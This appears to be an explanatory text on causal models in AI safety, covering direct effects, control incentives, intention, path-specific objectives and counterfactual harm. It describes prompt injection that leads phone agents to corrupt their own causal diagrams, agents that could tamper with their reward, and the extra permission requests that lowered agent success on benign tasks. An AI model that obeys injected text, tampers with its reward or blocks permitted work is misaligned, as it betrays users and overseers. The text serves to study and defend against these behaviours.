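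Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of a person who divides the day between work, exercise, sleep and everything else. To find the direct effect of work on health, one would have to increase the hours of work and hold the other three fixed, which is impossible because the four must add up to 24 hours. No experiment can separate the effect of working more from the effect of spending less time on something else.

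A logical link between variables can be less obvious than one variable being the sum of others. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a model with one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly. The second depends on the first, but saying "hello" does not cause saying it loudly. They conclude that different variables should never stand for logically related events. The values of a single variable, however, should exclude one another.

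### Consequences nobody drew

Leaving out a mediator changes whether an effect is called direct, as with the current, while an effect whose outcome is left out doesn't appear in the analysis at all. If the switch also cuts the ventilation in the next room and no variable represents the air there, every calculation about the injury is still correct, but the analysis omits the switch's effect on the air.

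Omitting a consequence can also make the variables already in the graph too crude. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a homeowner finds his front door stuck, and it opens only if he gives it a solid push. A modeller who considers only the door needs just two values for the push variable, solid push or no solid push, because a normal push has the same effect as no push. But the homeowner has also forgotten to disarm a burglar alarm that goes off at any push. Once the model includes the alarm, the variable needs a third value for a normal push, which sets off the alarm without opening the door.

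### Choosing variables well

Halpern and Hitchcock respond to these problems with standards for criticising a model. One standard bars logically related variables, and another tests stability. A lawyer can attack a model if the conclusion drawn from it about a cause keeps changing as the modeller adds variables. If the conclusion stops changing after some point, that is a strong reason to accept the model at that point.

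Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so otherwise. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, the two throws have the same role. Adding variables for whether each rock hits the bottle lets us identify Suzy's throw as the cause. These variables create an additional path from Suzy's throw to the bottle, which passes through her rock hitting it and then Billy's rock not hitting it. By contrast, adding a small brush fire between a lightning strike and a forest fire only lengthens an existing path, and Halpern and Hitchcock expect that such additions leave actual causes unchanged. They present this as an intuition and call for a mathematical account.

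The stability test can support the claim that the robot caused the injury, but it barely distinguishes actions by whether their effects are direct. Lengthening the path turned the robot's direct effect into an indirect one. That classification then stays the same, since the direct effect is zero in every graph from the second onwards, but nearly any action with a physical mechanism would also end up classified as indirect.

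The standards for choosing variables also leave much to judgment. *Causes and Explanations* (2013), which uses structural equations to define actual causes, contains some heuristics for the choice but no general theory. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) concludes that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that modellers can abuse.

Beckers and colleagues use a more technical method that allows linked variables in the model. They add a list of possible combinations of values and an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. In their example, one researcher records temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. The temperature is 35°C, and a patient suffers heatstroke at 40°C or above. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 produces no solution, because the equation for Celsius still gives 35. If the modeller disconnects the Celsius variable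 first, the constraint sets it to 40 and the patient suffers heatstroke. This method fixes models whose variables are linked by definition. With total cholesterol, it makes the ambiguity explicit, since several combinations of HDL and LDL satisfy the constraint, but someone still has to specify which one the intervention produces.

### Coarse and fine models

Research on causal abstraction gives each level of description its own causal model and uses a transformation to connect the detailed model to the coarse one. A coarse model of the cutting machine might contain only the press and the injury, while a detailed one contains all five variables. Both models predict the same outcome when the robot presses the switch, so the coarse model is a sound summary for predicting the effect of the press. Total cholesterol is a sound summary for predicting heart disease in the second cholesterol example,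 but a poor one in the first because different ways of reaching the same total lead to different risks.

Abstraction can thus show that a coarse variable hides something important, but it doesn't determine which level of detail to use when classifying an effect as direct or indirect. Both models of the machine are accurate, yet the robot's effect is direct in one and indirect in the other.

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) suggests that researchers keep levels of description in separate models because a single causal graph cannot represent them together properly. Take the energies of all the particles in a gas, their average, and a noisy measurement of that average. If you know the average, the individual energies add no information about the measurement. The average also adds nothing if you know all the energies, since you can calculate it from them. Yet the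 energies and the average together carry information about the measurement. These three facts are incompatible under the rules for reading independence off a causal graph, so no graph can show all of them.

One alternative starts with independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treats every variable as a function of them. It reworks Scott Garrabrant's proposal in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

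In a simple example with two coin tosses, each coin's history contains one factor. A third variable, whether the coins match, has both factors in its history, so each coin comes before it. With fair coins, the first coin is statistically independent of whether they match, but this holds only because the second coin is exactly fair, and a slight bias in that coin would make them dependent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. They prove the same for independence given a third variable.

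The framework gives some meaning to the idea that certain variables are more basic than others. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* considers a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. One could also call the symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Colour and number each depend on one factor, but whether the symbol is grue or bleen depends on both, so that variable is derived. This result depends on the choice of factors. If a fair coin decides the colour, then number and grueness are also independent, and one could use them as the factors and derive colour from them. One could also always use a model with a single factor, in which none of these variables is more basic than another.

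In this framework, if the cutting machine's current, motor and blade simply follow the press, all four variables have the same history, and none comes strictly before another. If the fuse can blow, the motor can stall and the blade can jam, each independently, the history grows at every step, so the variables are ordered from press to blade. The intermediate steps are then distinct because each can fail separately, which is close to Janzing and Garrido Mejia's idea that each should have its own elementary action. However, Garrabrant and colleagues do not define interventions, so their models do not yet provide direct or indirect effects to compare with Pearl's.

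### Who draws the graph for a deployed agent?

A developer, a regulator and an injured person's lawyer could each draw a defensible graph of the same agent, and they have different reasons for including or omitting variables. If a rule prohibited only direct harm, a developer could comply by adding the current to the graph as a variable between the agent's action and the harm.

The agent can also draw its own. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, tested a method called CIP, in which an agent built on a language model constructs a causal influence diagram of its task. It works as follows:

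1. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of available actions. It builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows, each with a description in words, and labels each utility node as concerning helpfulness or safety.
2. A program converts the diagram to text and puts it in the agent's prompt. Before acting, the agent has to identify its current place in the diagram and consider which consequences would be helpful or harmful.
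3. After each action, the model can revise the diagram in the light of what it has observed. The second and third steps then repeat.

Hahm and colleagues tested their method with four models from 2024 on three sets of tests. In MobileSafetyBench, agents operate a simulated Android phone, with 35 low-risk tasks, 35 high-risk tasks and 10 in which a message or post contains malicious instructions. RedCode-Exec contains 4,050 cases of risky code, and AgentHarm contains 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones. They compared the method with ordinary prompts and with prompts that told the agent to consider safety.

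On RedCode-Exec, an agent using GPT-4o refused 18 percent of the cases with an ordinary prompt, 31 percent with a safety prompt and 47 percent with CIP. Harmful code achieved its purpose in 70, 54 and 42 percent of cases respectively. On the high-risk phone tasks, the GPT-4o agent with CIP refused 80 percent, about three times the rate with the safety prompt, and resisted 7 of the 10 malicious instructions, compared with 1. But each action cost roughly three times as much with CIP, and success on low-risk phone tasks fell by up to 14 percent for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly because the agents asked for permission before reading text messages.

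Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared during the task. The refusal rate on the high-risk phone tasks was 37 percent without revision and 80 percent with it. In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to follow a suggestion Brian made in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about planning a theft. The initial diagram doesn't include this risk, but the agent adds it after reading the messages and refuses. On RedCode-Exec, where the danger is usually visible in the code from the start, revision raised the refusal rate by only half a percentage point.

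These results show that the method made the agents more cautious, but not that the diagrams were correct. An automatic check looked for structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts, but Hahm and colleagues report no test of whether the arrows matched real causal relationships. They also do not report a trial with the same nodes and scrambled arrows, which would have helped separate the value of the causal structure from that of an explicit list of risks.

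The published examples suggest that the distinction matters. In the diagram for forwarding a text message, a single arrow leads from the agent's choice of how to send it to a privacy violation. The violation is "direct" only because the diagram has no variable for what the message contains or who reads it. Another diagram represents executing some code and rejecting the task as two separate decisions, although they are alternatives and should be two values of one variable. A check for loops cannot detect this error.

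Attackers can also target the diagram. Hahm and colleagues found that agents using Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes after reading malicious instructions, so an outsider who could put text on the screen could influence the agent's account of what its actions would cause.

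## Means, side effects and objectives that leave out a causal path

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this example with a diagram in which arrows run from Bob's decision to both the payment and the car, but only the payment has an arrow to his utility. Both are effects of the fire, and the definitions of total, direct and indirect effects treat them alike. But Bob lit the fire to get the payment, and the loss of the car does nothing for him. The loss is a side effect, which is a consequence of an action that the agent does not use to reach its goal.

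The distinction between means and side effects matters to designers because training reinforces whatever raises an agent's score. If shifts in users' tastes bring clicks, training a recommender on clicks favours articles that shift tastes, and a more capable recommender will probably find more effective ones. Shifts that do not raise the score may still happen, but training does not favour them.

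### The instrumental control incentive

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues proposed the "intervention incentive" to define what an agent would like to influence. An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could get more expected utility by setting that variable however it liked. Decision analysts call this gain the "value of control". The 2019 paper quotes one definition of it as the most that someone should pay a hypothetical wizard to control the variable for them.

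A wizard can do things the agent cannot, so the 2019 definition covers variables such as the strength of gravity, which we might like to reduce but can't. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. They concluded that the definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's decisions, and replaced it with one that considers only the influence an agent can have through its own decision. Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this an instrumental control incentive.

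In the notation of the recommender example, let a* be an action that maximises expected utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the mediator M if, for some other action a,

E[Y(a*, M(a))] ≠ E[Y(a*)]

On the left, the agent takes its best action, but M has the value it would have had after a. If this changes expected utility, the action's influence on M matters to the agent. When several actions are optimal, the condition must hold for each of them. When the agent observes something before acting, both expected utilities are conditional on what it observed.

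With the original two articles, the sensational one is optimal. The two sides are 0.30 and 0.50 clicks per user, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on taste. The difference of −0.20 is the natural indirect effect of going back to the default article. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition corresponds to a natural indirect effect in general. Bob has no such incentive on Alice's car, because restoring it after the fire would leave his utility unchanged, whereas taking away the payment would lower his utility.

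The older concept, the intervention incentive, is still useful because a designer's graph may be wrong about what the agent can affect. Players of Super Mario have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code, and an agent could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its own reward. If the graph has no arrow from the agent's moves to the reward mechanism, then according to the graph the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that mechanism. It does have an intervention incentive, from which the designer can see that the mechanism would be worth tampering with if the agent found a way.

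### What the graph can establish

A designer can often check for instrumental control incentives without knowing any numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through that variable. The recommender graph has such a path through taste (A → M → Y), but Bob's graph has none through the car.

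"Admits" means that the incentive exists in at least one model with that graph. The proof has two parts:

- If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change the utility. Giving the variable the value it would have had after another action then makes no difference to utility, whatever the functions are.
- If there is a path, one can construct a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is zero. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1. Setting the variable to the value it would have had after choosing 0 reduces the utility to 0.

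So if the graph is correct, a missing path rules the incentive out, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. Suppose the sensational article gave some users a taste for such articles and put an equal number off them. The arrow from article to taste would still be correct, but the share of users with the taste would be the same after either article. With independent noise terms, the influence on taste would then not affect expected clicks, so the recommender would have no incentive to exert it. The graph also can't show how strong an incentive is, because the path is the same whether the influence adds 0.20 clicks per user or 0.001.

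The test is useful for redesigning systems. Everitt and colleagues (2019) consider a question-answering system rewarded for correct predictions. If people trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. This causal path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

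Stuart Armstrong's proposed solution, the counterfactual oracle, uses a biased coin to decide whether people read each answer. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero even if it is correct. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns a reward if it turns out to be right. Heads removes the arrows into the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system cannot influence events when it would gain from doing so.

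### Intention

An incentive is a reason that an agent has, whether or not it acts for that reason. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were also certain to cause the outcome. Bob intends to cause the insurance payment when he burns down his garage, because he would have no reason to burn it down if the insurer would pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

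Applied to taste in the recommender, the condition is

E[Y(a₁)] ≤ E[Y(a₀, M(a₁))]

The tests for intention and for an instrumental control incentive both use a nested counterfactual. The incentive test keeps the sensational article but removes its effect on taste, which lowers clicks from 0.50 to 0.30. In the intention test, the article is removed and its effect on taste is kept. Clicks are then 0.22, which is below 0.50, so the change in taste is not a sufficient reason for choosing the sensational article, even though the recommender has an incentive to cause that change.

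An outcome can be one of several reasons for a choice. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Their full definition allows a set of outcomes to explain a choice jointly, as long as no smaller set would explain it. The charity also signs Alice up for its newsletter, but the newsletter is not in the set because guaranteeing it adds nothing to her reasons.

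The definition distinguishes between outcomes of the same variable. Suppose a surgical robot operates on a patient who would certainly die otherwise, and the operation fails. The robot has an incentive to influence whether the patient lives, and its operation was a cause of the death, but it intended the patient to survive. Withholding surgery would have guaranteed death, so it was no better for the robot than operating with some chance of success.

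Intention also depends on which outcomes the agent can cause. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that earns utility when a user watches, including when the user falls asleep with the app running. An earlier definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, implies that the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, because that is its best possible outcome, even though it can't influence sleep. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result because it attributes an intention only where the agent's decision caused the outcome.

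Intention also differs from instrumental control incentives in that it concerns the policy an agent actually follows, whether or not that policy is optimal, and depends on the agent's own causal model. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because in his causal model the pedestrian and the uncle were two people. The same graphical test still applies to both concepts. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

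An agent can still be to blame for a side effect. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A person who bombs a plane to claim insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. The definition by Ward and colleagues covers only direct intent, so under it the bomber does not intend anyone to die.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

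This definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility, which outsiders rarely do. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which an observer makes an outcome happen regardless of what the agent does and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would respond optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

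One of their cases is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. By default, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin directly in front of it, but the agent still went to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change its behaviour, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

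Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model recommended calling for emergency help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This change is some evidence that the model had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

In another exchange, the model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues discuss two explanations. The extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, in which case it had not intended to teach the user this. Or the model may already have known what the text was about, and the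 explicit mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A prompt that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new information, so a changed answer is weak evidence of what the model intended before.

### Leaving a path out of the objective

If the graph shows that an agent may have reason to influence something it should leave alone, designers could try to write a better reward. Sometimes nobody knows how. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the term "delicate" for a part of the environment that is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. They give several reasons why specifying the reward may be hard:

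- It may be unethical to rank the possible values, as with users' political beliefs, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking.
- If the delicate variable is the mechanism that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also disable the penalty for altering it.
- The law may forbid deliberate influence, as with the market price of an asset.
- Designers may want to keep roles separate, in the way that judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

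Leaving the variable out of the reward does not by itself remove the agent's incentive to change it. The recommender is rewarded only for clicks, but it still has an incentive to change taste because taste affects clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues instead train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts only the part of an action's effect that does not pass through the delicate variable. For the recommender, it works as follows:

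1. Choose the delicate variable, here taste.
2. Choose a default action, here the default article.
3. Compute the taste each user would have if the recommender had taken the default action.
4. Score each possible action by the clicks it would bring from users with that taste.

The score is E[Y(a, M(a₀))]. It differs from the natural direct effect only by E[Y(a₀)], which is the same for every action, so the agent ranks articles by their natural direct effects.

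The agent still acts in the real environment, where articles change taste. But it is optimal for a modified graph with no path from its action to taste, so by the graphical test it has no instrumental control incentive on taste in that graph. This holds only if the taste used in the fourth step does not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored.

When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, its actions can also affect a user's taste indirectly. An article might affect the user's loyalty to the site today and, through loyalty, their taste next week. The objective therefore leaves out the arrows into taste from the rest of the environment as well as those from the actions. It also needs an assumption about later actions, and Farquhar and colleagues assume that the agent will follow the policy it currently expects to follow. They compute the score in simulation, because experiments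 alone cannot generally determine it when effects span several steps.

### A third article

Suppose the recommender can also choose a third article, A = 2. It leaves 20 percent of users with a taste for sensational articles, the same share as the default, and it brings 0.3 clicks from users without that taste and 0.4 from users with it. Its expected clicks are 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32. The last column of the table holds taste at its default distribution:

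| | P(M = 1) | Clicks at M = 0 | Clicks at M = 1 | Total clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default article (A = 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sensational article (A = 1) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Third article (A = 2) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A recommender that maximises total clicks chooses the sensational article, which gets 0.50 clicks per user against 0.32 for the third article. With the path-specific objective, it chooses the third article, which scores 0.32 against 0.30 for the next best. The company gives up 0.18 clicks per user because the sensational article's lead comes from the change in taste, which this objective leaves out.

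### Choosing the default

The sensational article loses by only 0.02, and the result depends on which action is the default. If a share p of users has the taste under the default action, the sensational article scores 0.2 + 0.5p and the third article scores 0.3 + 0.1p, so the sensational article wins whenever p is above 0.25. If the designers took the sensational article as the default, p would be 0.6, and the sensational article would score 0.50 and the third article 0.36.

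To some extent the method should work this way. If many users already like sensational articles for reasons of their own, a recommender that serves them such articles is not exploiting a taste it created. But a company that used its existing recommender as the default would also treat that recommender's past effects on users' tastes as natural.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain the default value. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate variable would develop under a policy the designers trust. If the designers cannot simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how the variable tends to change by itself. The simplest option is to hold the variable at its current value, which is reasonable if they expect little change.

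Several earlier proposals are versions of the same method. In the recommender example by Everitt and colleagues, the system earns reward for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. In effect, the designers hold the delicate variable fixed. The predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, which the designers can ensure, for example, by training the model on posts that people see individually.

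### Two experiments

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way does this and collects 10. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as the delicate variable and scores the agent as if the person were still blocking the short path. Pushing the person then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path and collects 1.

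In a variant, the agent takes a random action 10 percent of the time, so it occasionally barges by accident. It then takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way, and its average return rises to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues also score the agents on a corrected objective that deducts 11 for barging:

| | Ordinary return | Return with a penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 10 | −1 |
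| Path-specific agent | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific agent with random errors | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In a task this simple, the designers could just add the penalty, but the method is for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be. The random errors also show a limit of the objective. Farquhar and colleagues think it is often desirable for the agent to adapt to the new situation. However, an agent with no reason to push someone into a river also has no reason to pull them out, because the objective leaves out both good and bad effects on the delicate variable.

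The second experiment uses a simulated recommender that other researchers built to study how systems change their users. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose the articles and learn from the results, and every 10 steps, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as acceptable to influence, since good service can earn it. They used the path-specific score to decide which networks to copy.

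Across 100 random seeds of the simulation, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. The networks were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Another method, which moves the networks to different groups of users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

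None of the methods stopped the drift. Preferences changed even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users grow fonder of anything they see. Preferences changed faster under an accurate recommender, which shows users the same topics more often. The simulation assumes that users grow fonder of what they see, so its results show what the objective does under that assumption and are not evidence that real users respond this way.

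### When unintended influence is harmless

The path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to influence the delicate variable, but its actions can still affect that variable. The objective is safe only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

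The original two-article example shows what happens without stability. If the third article is unavailable, the path-specific scores are 0.14 for the default article and 0.30 for the sensational one. The recommender still chooses the sensational article, and 60 percent of users still end up with a taste for such articles. The change in taste no longer counts in the article's favour, but it doesn't count against the article either. If the taste harms people, the harm is the same as before.

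In a more worrying example from Farquhar and colleagues, the content that best fits a user's current view of the world might also radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still choose that content because it is interesting. Carey and colleagues make the related point that having no incentive to control one variable means little in practice if controlling a proxy for it leads to the same decisions. For example, a recommender allowed to gain from building loyalty but not from changing taste could show much the same articles if those that build loyalty also change taste.

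Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The case for the reward program seems stronger, because an agent is unlikely to rewrite it by accident and most of the danger comes from an agent with a reason to try. Political preferences have withstood advertisers and campaigners, but that is limited evidence that they would withstand a system that chooses much of what a person reads every day.

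Stability is also hard to establish. A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but no amount of testing can show that it is stable under all behaviour, because anything that deliberate action can damage is by definition vulnerable to some actions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They add that earlier methods of the same kind assumed stability without acknowledging it.

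### Penalising change instead

Another approach is to penalise the agent for changing its environment. Suppose the recommender's score is total clicks minus λ times the increase, relative to the default, in the share of users with a taste for sensational articles. The sensational article raises that share by 0.4, so it scores 0.50 − 0.4λ, and the recommender chooses the third article if λ is above 0.45. If only the original two articles are available, the recommender chooses the default when λ is above 0.9. The path-specific objective would not have prevented the increase in that case.

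A penalty can therefore protect a variable that is not stable, but someone has to decide how much each change matters, which designers wanted to avoid when they treated the variable as delicate. The penalty also puts the variable back into the objective. A path now runs from the article through taste to the penalty, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on taste, this time to keep it from changing. If the penalty applies to any departure from users' initial tastes, the recommender gains by preventing even changes that have other causes. For example, if a long criminal trial would have made many users interested in crime stories, the recommender has a reason to steer them away from the subject. Farquhar and colleagues stress that their aim is neither to keep the delicate variable constant nor to make the agent avoid influencing it.

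Removing the incentive makes sense if the main danger is that an agent will find clever ways to exploit a variable. But if ordinary use already does damage, as in the simulated recommender, only a method that accounts for the change can prevent it.

The path-specific objective also depends heavily on the graph. Farquhar and colleagues list practical difficulties that include choosing the variables and needing to observe psychological states such as beliefs. They also call the question of what counts as delicate ethically complicated. If the designers leave taste out of the recommender graph, the whole effect counts as direct and the path-specific score equals total clicks. The recommender then chooses the sensational article, even though the designers have removed every problematic incentive shown in their graph.

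## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened otherwise

A path-specific objective removes a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes, but it does not measure whether the recommender leaves anyone worse off. That requires a definition of harm. Under the most widely held definition in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her overall if she would have been worse off. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, expresses this as a comparison between how the person fares after an event and how she fares in the closest possible world where the event does not occur.

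A person can have a bad outcome after an action without being harmed by it. If a drug does nothing and the patient dies of a disease that would have killed her anyway, the drug did not harm her.

### From the account to a formula

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a quantity that a structural causal model can supply. They compare the action a with a default action a₀, which can be doing nothing but doesn't have to be. In context x and with outcome y, the harm is

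h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(a₀) = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(a₀, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. The terms mean the following:

- The context x covers relevant facts that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history.
- U(a, x, y) is the utility the person actually received, and U(a₀, x, y\*) is what she would have received if the default action had led to y\*.
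- P(Y(a₀) = y\* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y\*, given what actually happened. Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals gives this probability.
- The maximum keeps the difference in utility when the default would have been better for the person, and replaces it with zero otherwise.

Swapping the two utilities inside the maximum gives the benefit. Averaging over the outcomes an action might produce gives its expected harm and expected benefit, which an agent can use before it acts.

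The formula counts only losses. If it also counted gains, one person's gain would cancel another's loss, and a drug that saves four people and kills one would get the same score as a drug that saves three and kills no one.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 percent.

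In the causal model, three independent traits determine what happens to a patient. Half of patients are robust, which means they survive without treatment. Forty percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. Taking no treatment as the default and counting survival as 1 and death as 0, we can sort the patients into four groups:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
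| Survive with or without treatment | 50% | 40% |
| Survive only with treatment (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Survive only without treatment (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Die with or without treatment | 20% | 10% |

The harm of treatment 2 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the share of patients who are both robust and allergic. This assumes the two traits are independent, which a trial that recorded only survival could not establish. The harm is 0.5 for a patient who has died after treatment 2, because half of allergic patients would have survived untreated, and zero for a patient who has died after treatment 1.

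Benefit minus harm is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default, here 0.8 − 0.5, because subtracting people's losses from their gains leaves the ordinary change in utility. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues assert that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but they cite no evidence of this.

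### Penalising harm

To make an agent prefer treatment 1, they subtract a multiple of the harm from its utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

V is the harm-penalised utility, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. In general, the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings more than 1 + λ extra units of benefit.

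A harm-averse agent will also give up some expected utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer improves treatment 2 so that only 15 percent of patients are allergic to it. The treatment now saves 85 percent of patients, and its harm is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The agent still prefers treatment 1 if λ is above about 0.67, although five more patients in every hundred die under treatment 1.

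Another example in the paper shows that penalising harm differs from penalising risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and refund her $80.

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts λ times the variance from the expected return, chooses a smaller multiple as λ rises, and cancels the investment once λ passes about 0.0031. It never makes the clever trade, although that would leave Alice $10 better off whatever the market did. Cancelling removes the variance of her return, whereas the trade leaves it unchanged, and the assistant does not distinguish between risks it creates and risks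 Alice had already taken.

The assistant never makes the trade in this example, but with different numbers it could. At the point where it starts to cancel, cancelling scores 80 and the trade scores 78.75, so it would have chosen the trade if the certain gain had been $12. However large the certain gain is, though, an assistant with a high enough λ will prefer to cancel.

The harm-averse assistant's default is to leave the investment alone, so doing that counts as harmless. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51 because it forfeits gains Alice might have made, so the assistant never cancels. However, it multiplies the investment by 20 unless its harm-aversion weight, λ, is above about 11.9. If Alice would have lost $100 on the original investment, she then loses $2,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents can still handle risk badly.

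### What the theorems about factual objectives prove

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores an action using only the context, the action and the actual outcome. Ordinary rewards and human ratings are factual, but harm-penalised utility is not, because it also depends on what would have happened under the default action.

They call an action strictly harmful if the agent has an alternative with at least as much expected utility for the user and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful if maximising it can lead to such an action. They prove three things:

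1. Harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful if λ is positive. An alternative with at least as much utility and less harm would have scored higher.
2. Suppose the user's utility depends enough on outcomes that the best result of the default action is better than the worst result of some other action, and vice versa. Then outcomes could come to depend on actions in a way that makes the user's own expected utility a strictly harmful objective.
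3. If this overlap holds among the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is some such change that makes it strictly harmful.

An agent that maximises expected utility never picks an action with lower expected utility than an alternative, so in the second theorem its choice can be strictly harmful only if the two actions have equal expected utility. The theorem proves that such an agent can be indifferent to harm, but not that it would give up any utility to cause harm.

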